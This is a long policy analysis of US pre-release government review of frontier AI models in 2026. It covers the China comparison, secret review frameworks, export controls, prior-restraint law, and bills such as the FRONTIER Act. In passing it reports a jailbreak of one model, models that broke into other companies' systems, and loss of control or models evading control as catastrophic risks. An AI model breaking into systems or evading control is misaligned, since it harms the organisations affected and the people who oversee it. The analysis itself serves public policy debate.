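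China may be moving towards broader tests. Rules that took effect in July 2026 require companies to assess the safety of companion chatbots before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. In November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, but it suggests that many of the people Sacks wants to outcompete see some value in such tests.

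Opponents can draw a different lesson from China, their best example of a light requirement becoming a licensing system. The country's first algorithm rules, in 2022, gave companies ten working days after launch to register. Regulators later began withholding approval until a model satisfied them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that Washington's "justifiable initial intentions can mirror Beijing very quickly." Sacks reportedly feared the same progression when he called Trump in May. The comparison is imperfect because companies in the United States can challenge an agency in court.

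The Chinese system is also consistent with the concern that large companies shape the rules. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the AI companies 01.AI and MiniMax among the drafters of the national safety standard for generative AI. Start-ups that did not help write the standard must also meet it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the American lead at the end of 2026 range from about four to ten months, depending on the test. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

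Two months earlier, on October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and scientific research tasks, as well as more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version.

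Private questions matter because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Both figures compare types of model rather than countries, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. He blamed export controls on chips, China's own immature chips, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

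Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months therefore looks reasonable. His alarm over Kimi K3 in July looks less reasonable because it relied heavily on a leaderboard for one kind of programming. The American lead seems to have widened in the months after the government forced one model off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back another. This counts against the prediction that a few weeks of delay would quickly give China the lead, though it doesn't show that the interventions helped.

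Opponents could reply that an average doesn't show how few companies the American lead depends on. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese labs. A review that delays one of the three affects a large part of frontier AI development in the US, while losing any single lab would have little effect on China.

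### What a month is worth when the lead is short

A review delay matters more when the United States has a smaller lead. If the lead is six to nine months, a 30-day delay gives up between a ninth and a sixth of it. If the lead were three years, the same delay would matter much less.

But the calculation treats a delay in release as a delay in development. While officials test a finished model, its developer can keep training the next one and use the finished model internally to help. If every model comes out 30 days late, the tenth is also 30 days late, not 300, so the lead in public products shrinks by a month in total.

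The harm from review would grow over time if review slowed the research itself. A lab might earn less money to spend on computing power, or learn less from its users. Officials might also restrict use of the model inside the company. The Commerce Department's June directive restricted use by Anthropic's foreign employees, but the June order sets no limit on a developer's own use of its model.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, also reduces the competitive disadvantage of a delay. A Chinese lab can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access, so delaying an American model by a month may also delay some of its imitators. Nobody seems to have measured how much of China's progress depends on distillation. If a large part does, a short delay might hardly change the gap between American and Chinese models.

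The size of the gap also limits what review can achieve for security. If a Chinese lab will publish an equally skilled open-weight model in four months, defenders have at most four months to use the American one first. A 30-day head start would give them a valuable share of that time. Holding the American model back for a year would achieve little, because attackers would have the Chinese one for the last eight months. In some areas there may be no gap. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models at hacking, although OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A lead of a few months is therefore a reason to keep reviews short and start them early, but it is a poor reason to skip them.

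Voluntary review puts the labs that take part at a competitive disadvantage because, as Frazier and Rozenshtein observe, they ship later than labs that don't. A careful company then loses time to its least careful American rival as well as to China. Compulsory review would remove the disadvantage against American rivals, which is one reason some developers might prefer it.

### Foreign customers after the June withdrawals

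American companies also compete for customers abroad, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave those customers a reason to look elsewhere. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research company Gartner told its clients that no government had cut off an AI model that customers were already using before, and that it would probably happen again. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes.

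These are early reactions, and there is little evidence yet of lost sales. The European Union announced its plan to depend less on foreign technology before the directive, so the withdrawals can't have caused it. Use of open Chinese models surged around that time, but Axios linked the surge to customers trying to cut costs. Leicht pointed out that no other country is close to the United States in data centres or chip production. Customers who want the strongest models still have to buy American ones.

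Supporters of review can fairly say that customers were reacting to the sudden loss of a working product. A review completed before launch, under published rules, would have spared them that disruption.

Even an orderly review system might not completely reassure organisations outside the US. When the government began to relax its controls on Mythos 5, US organisations got the model back first, so a bank in Toronto could reasonably expect to wait longer than one in New York. If the Toronto bank's managers care more about certainty than about having the best model, they may prefer one they can download and keep.

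### What an accident would cost the industry

Supporters also argue that the industry has more to lose from a disaster than from delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted in May that, without a settled process, the White House would improvise its response to a serious AI cyberattack under pressure. They wrote that the long-term choice was between careful regulation now and regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later".

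The government took Fable 5 off the market 17 days after their article appeared. Nobody has reported any victims of the jailbreak that led to this decision. An attack that shut down hospitals would presumably bring much harsher measures, perhaps like the pause in development that Sanders and Casar want.

The Fable 5 case also shows a weakness in the argument that review protects the industry from a backlash. US officials had helped test the model's safeguards before release, but the government was no calmer when a new problem appeared. Review protects the industry only if it prevents the accident or if officials will stand by a model they have already examined.

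In June, Sacks told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, though he was open to seeing some. In September, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems, he still said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The break-ins were not catastrophes, but they made his claim about evidence harder to defend.

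*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the former czar would rely on product liability instead of approval. In the European Union, strict liability rules for products start to apply on December 9, 2026. Liability avoids most of the burdens cited in the innovation case, because developers can release every model on time and a small developer pays nothing unless its product hurts someone. But it is weakest against catastrophes and untraceable attacks, the harms that worry security specialists most.

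## The case against government discretion

Some critics worry more about who decides, and on what grounds, than about how long review takes. If officials can hold back a model without following published rules, they can do it for bad reasons, and outsiders may never find out. The libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress rarely agree about regulation, but both object to this kind of power.

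Some of these critics want government review. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says frontier models should be "rigorously tested for safety and security," but objects that the administration won't explain how it tests them or makes its decisions. The Center for American Progress would even let a president restrict a model for a limited time if Congress wrote the rules first.

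### Three ways to misuse the power

The Center describes three abuses that the present arrangement would allow. It presents them as hypothetical and does not allege that any has happened.

In the first, the government names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The Republicans could use the new model for campaign work and to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, while the Democrats waited. Even a 13-day preview, like GPT-5.6's, would matter a good deal in late October. The June order would make this somewhat harder. Developers and the government choose partners jointly, so officials would need a company that was willing to go along or afraid to refuse, and the stated purpose of early access is to protect critical infrastructure. But the list of partners is secret, so the Democrats might not learn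 of the Republicans' access until after the vote.

In the second case, the president could hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested, released its own. This is probably the easiest abuse to carry out, because officials could ask the company for another round of tests instead of refusing approval. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's records, mentions that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. A few weeks' delay just before an offering could cost a company far more than the lost sales. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, conceded that choosing partners lets officials "pick winners and losers."

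Outsiders would find it hard to tell favouritism from caution. For example, no published rule explains why officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 but apparently not GPT-6 Astra.

In the third case, officials privately tell a developer to change what its model says about some political subject before they will clear it. Chinese regulators make such demands openly. The Center finds this case easy to imagine because Trump has already signed an order against "woke AI". That order covers what federal agencies buy, and customers are entitled to set requirements, but a demand attached to a release would affect what every user reads. It would also be hard to detect, since developers often adjust their models' answers and a company that had given in would have little reason to say so.

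The Center concedes that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But its argument is about the design of the system and applies to "any president", so hypothetical cases still matter. A Republican who trusts Trump with this power would also be giving it to his successors.

### The unpublished framework

The critics' best evidence is how little the government has disclosed. When the administration finished its framework for voluntary review in August, an official acknowledged that it was not classified. But according to the Protect Democracy complaint, the official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

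Some of the contents reached the press through companies that had seen the text. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese business report on the August White House meeting, 高 (2026) says that the framework covers only closed models. Officials told the companies they would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now, so the framework leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release. Five Democratic senators, who wanted clear rules instead of shifting instructions, had written to the White House before the meeting to ask how it would evaluate models and why it had used export controls against Anthropic.

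In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute also tests American models before release.

Protect Democracy requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on September 1. Later that month it narrowed its request to the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified hacking benchmark.

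On October 30 the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them from the official index:

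| Records | Pages | The government's grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order, May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

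The government's explanation for the 28 messages is plausible. It says it drew the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, and thieves could also be interested in a list of organisations with early access to a hacking tool. Its explanation for the framework is harder to accept, because the national security exemption applies only to properly classified material and an official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or parts of it may have been classified all along. The government now says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." No court appears to have ruled on that claim.

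The index also shows that officials were still writing to labs on September 17 about partners cleared for early access, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The selection of partners therefore continued into the autumn, even though no developer announced a delay. The government's search identified only one record on its legal authority, a draft of the executive order itself, so any fuller legal analysis either does not exist or was not found.

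### Who controls the testing centre

The government has also stopped publishing some of its test results. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's new order. Cairncross's office later ran the August meeting. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. A pause during a reorganisation is reasonable, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

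By then its staff were also answering to the White House. In October Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official had mentioned coordination problems. In November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to its new task force and the risk report it had commissioned.

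Some people told the Associated Press that the change could give the centre more prominence and money by moving it closer to the president. A shared chain of command could also spare developers from dealing with several agencies that want different things. The centre was never as independent as the Federal Reserve, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss.

Still, an informal arrangement leaves few records. If a tester's unwelcome finding is dropped between a draft and a briefing, there may be no written order to remove it and no published report to compare with the draft. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. The Center has the opposite worry, that officials will punish companies, but the same secrecy would hide either abuse. The centre has also lost two directors this year, and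 the head of its parent institute is filling in.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Critics who expect retaliation usually cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. That dispute shows how the same administration behaved when an AI company refused a demand, and how courts responded, though it concerns military purchasing rather than pre-release review.

Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply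 chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

No US company had publicly received this label before, according to CGTN (2026). The label stops military contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

The government says the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that judges should review national security claims. But he thought a vital supplier with a veto creates real uncertainty for the military.

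That would be a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to apply a label that suggests sabotage. The courts have split over the label. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon had used two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two places.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

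The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the label during the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to reasoning quoted by MeriTalk. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the government, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The technology industry group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

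Critics can take Lin's ruling as a judicial finding that officials punished an AI company for its views. The ruling doesn't show that the Commerce Department had the same motive when it forced Fable 5 off the market in June. The department was responding to an outside report of a jailbreak, and it lifted its controls within three weeks. But Anthropic was suing the government at the time, and officials explained so little that nobody could rule out retaliation.

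### What export controls allow

The June directive relied on export-control law, which Congress rewrote in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act is meant to keep American goods and technology from strengthening hostile armed forces or spreading weapons of mass destruction, and to support American foreign policy. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled goods or technology go to foreigners. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did to Nvidia in 2022 over sales of advanced AI chips to China.

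Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. Protect Democracy says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Under that pressure, a company will shut a model down first and argue afterwards.

The law doesn't fit chatbots well. When a customer in France uses a hosted model, only the answers cross the border. The government could argue that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would be harder to argue about a recipe or a homework answer, yet the directive barred foreigners from the whole model. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. That doesn't make the use unlawful, and no court seems to have tested it before the controls ended.

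Export controls would also make a poor general system of review. They restrict foreigners' access, so Americans could in principle keep using a model that officials considered too dangerous. They generally don't cover already published software, so they would be of little use once a developer had released open weights.

Export controls appeal to officials because they are quick to impose and hard to challenge. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute that outsiders use to challenge federal agencies. Officials therefore don't have to seek public comment, and a company can't ask a judge to overturn a decision simply for being arbitrary. The company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised.

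Mark and Scher, who favour approval, think a licensing system would need a new statute because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. A permanent licensing system built on export letters would be an obvious target for a legal challenge on these grounds.

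### Why a voluntary programme is hard to challenge

A programme that companies are free to refuse may be even harder to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court normally reviews only final agency actions that change someone's legal rights or duties, which a request does not do. The president is not an agency under the act, and executive orders usually end by stating that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. OpenAI could not easily have claimed that the government ordered it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, because officials insisted that it did not need permission.

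Outsiders are in an even weaker position. A start-up left off the list of partners would have to show that the government, not the developer, had excluded it, and that the exclusion had caused it real harm. It can't do that without seeing the list. Protect Democracy makes this point in its complaint: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." That is why the main lawsuit so far is over access to documents. If Protect Democracy wins, the public will be able to read the framework, but the judge will not have decided whether it is lawful.

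Judges sometimes find government requests coercive even when they are called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told distributors that certain books were unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike.

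A developer could use these cases to challenge a secret demand to change a model's political answers, but it would need evidence of a threat and would have to be willing to sue an administration that could delay its next product. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, calls the current arrangement a system of soft compliance. She told a newspaper that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

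### Whether approval is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from speaking or publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. Critics of licensing argue that a model is made of code and produces text, so a law that forbids its release without permission is a prior restraint.

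Opponents' best precedent is a lawsuit over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999. By then the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing, and the judges objected that its rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or proper court review.

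The case involved the same department, the same type of control and much the same complaint as in June 2026. But the decision is not a binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules before that panel ruled.

It also concerned source code. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, which researchers read and discuss, but not the weights. The weights are billions of numbers that control what a computer does and convey nothing to a human reader. On that view, a researcher wouldn't need permission to publish a paper on how to train a model, but the government could still require permission to release the trained model.

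Supporters of review add that the government can regulate what code does, even when the code is protected speech. In 2001 another federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted its function. A licensing law could likewise target a model's ability to break into computer networks, regardless of the opinions in its output. This reply seems persuasive for hacking and weapons.

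It works less well for the model's ordinary output. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, but not to give the model its own speech rights. Withdrawing a chatbot because of its hacking skills also takes a writing tool from millions of people. The law is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

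The legal risk therefore depends on what reviewers test. Testing whether a model can break into a network has little to do with the views expressed in its answers. If reviewers tested for political bias or bad advice to children, they would be judging the content of those answers, and a court would probably demand a much stronger justification. Some of the broader reviews that family groups and progressives want would face this problem.

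An approval requirement could survive even if courts treated it as a restraint on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court allowed prior review only with safeguards. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film banned, and prove its case there, and the court had to rule promptly. Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval law could pass under this line of cases. None of these safeguards is publicly known to exist in the current American arrangement.

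### The protections critics ask for

Critics who accept some form of review want protections much like those in *Freedman*, but in different combinations. The Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly letting Congress override a restriction. Anthropic asked in June for a transparent process set by statute, and its draft bill would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model.

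| Protection | The problem it would solve | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials could not invent a standard for a company they disliked, or choose partners by party | Vague criteria would leave nearly as much discretion as secret ones |
| Deadlines | Officials could not refuse a model quietly by never deciding | An overstretched agency might clear or reject models without proper tests |
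| Written reasons | Courts and Congress could compare how officials treated rival firms | Officials could still make unrecorded demands, or classify their reasons |
| Appeal to a court | A judge could reverse a mistaken or vindictive decision | Judges often defer to the government on national security |
| An independent agency | The president could not dictate the result of a test or a release decision | Companies could still gain too much influence over the agency |

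Publishing criteria would probably do the most good with the fewest drawbacks. Officials could publish the level of ability that triggers a restriction but keep the test questions secret, as examiners do, to address their fear that open rules would help developers or attackers prepare for the tests. They could also name trusted partners after the model's general release, when most of the security reason for hiding them is gone, so that a political party left out of one preview would at least know before the next.

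Review deadlines need a rule on whether a model is approved or refused if the government doesn't respond in time. Allowing a short extension that requires a senior official's signature and a written reason would make either rule less risky.

Appeals have to be fast. Lin's first order against the Pentagon came about three weeks after the designation, which is quick for a federal court, but Fable 5 was back online after 19 days. A company in the same position would usually lose less by negotiating than by appealing, unless the law required a hearing within days and let the judge see classified evidence. Mark and Scher raise the opposite concern, that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. An agency that had to complete a long process before acting could act too late. A brief emergency restriction that expires unless a judge extends it would address much of both concerns.

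Independence is the hardest protection to secure. Congress could move the testing centre out of the Commerce Department, give its director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings. But the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, so a fixed term might not stop a president from firing the director. A duty to publish would be easier to enforce and would let outsiders see when a release decision departed from the testers' findings.

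## Proposals between voluntary testing and full approval

Members of both parties in Congress have drafted bills that would provide some of the protections those critics want. These bills would not make developers stop work until a new agency was ready to review it, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. Most combine published test results, outside evaluators and a power to stop a model in an emergency. They differ mainly in who would hold that power and how sure the holder must be before using it.

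### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, says news of Mythos's hacking skills helped persuade Trahan. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

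Most of the criticism concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states then signed a letter against the preemption clause.

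The sponsors kept the part on frontier models, narrowed the preemption and introduced the result on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, supports the new bill and notes that it was better received than the June draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called that draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

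### Who must publish what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties that depend on a developer's size. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Any company that releases one must publish a report by the day of release with the results of its own tests for catastrophic risk. The company must also report critical incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

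Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. About every three months, they send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries partly address the objection that a check at release comes too late for the most dangerous systems.

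Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period. For them, a licensed independent verification organisation must judge whether the framework is good enough. King compares the two checks to grading an essay, where it takes a moment to see that a student has answered the question but much longer to decide whether the argument is sound.

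The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes harm that adds up across separate incidents, such as a chatbot harming thousands of teenagers one at a time.

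A developer that breaks the publication and reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the department receives the full version.

### How verification organisations would work

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

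The developer chooses its verifier, which reports at least every six months. The report goes to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The public gets a redacted copy.

The verifiers apply an unusual standard, under which protection against catastrophic risk is "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk of disaster than a less useful one. This approach is reasonable, but there is no agreed method for comparing faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

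An unfavourable report from the verifier does not stop a release either. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, refuses it access or doesn't respond to its findings. It sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, though the department's later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The FRONTIER Act combines disclosure and outside assessment with a power to suspend, but it does not create a licensing system for models.

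King thinks the bill is stronger for leaving technical standards to specialists, because tests written into law would soon be out of date. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic for "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. But the specialists may not have the methods yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a similar plan from OpenAI for relying on audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods did not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to judge verifiers' plans before anyone could show that the methods worked.

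### When the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training, release or internal use. It could also be narrow, for example applying to one group of users or lasting only until the developer added a particular safeguard.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, and Congress must get a copy within three days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the department must show that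 adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Restricting the model for longer requires a final order with a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Anyone who violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

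Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had followed it, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, a judge might never consider whether the evidence had justified it.

If these rules had applied when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, Anthropic would have received a specific explanation, a list of conditions and a hearing date, instead of a letter with little detail. But the controls lasted 18 days, within the 45-day limit, so the company still would not have had a judge's ruling on the evidence.

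The bill would also make its emergency power the only one officials could use to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction would cover the president and any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release. A developer in OpenAI's position last June could therefore ask a court whether an informal request to hold back a model counted as such an action. Officials could try to avoid the restriction by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

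An order would bind the developer and those who knowingly work with it, but not strangers who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It uses nearly the same numbers for catastrophic harm as the FRONTIER Act and also relies on outside evaluators. But the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and a judge, not the Secretary, would decide whether to block a model.

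*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that this period starts when they complete their assessment. The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own case.

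Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

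Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court requirement in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the law should guard against abuse of the substantial power to halt a model, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that officials never use the power. He compared the process to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that AI accidents could be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that in a workplace emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

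Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because it lost its best models for weeks after an unexplained letter. Its proposal also comes closer to the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case. But the draft might not prevent a repeat of June. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said that it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If both are right, the bar is narrower than it sounds, and officials could still send the same kind of letter.

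The company has since distanced itself from the text. On December 8, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported on a post in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that staff had turned its policy framework into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices. He said that the result, which he had not read, was not even a first draft of a bill and that its preemption clause was too broad.

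### The Senate draft and the AI Risk Evaluation Act

Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, have been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They have not published any text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms as of mid-September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

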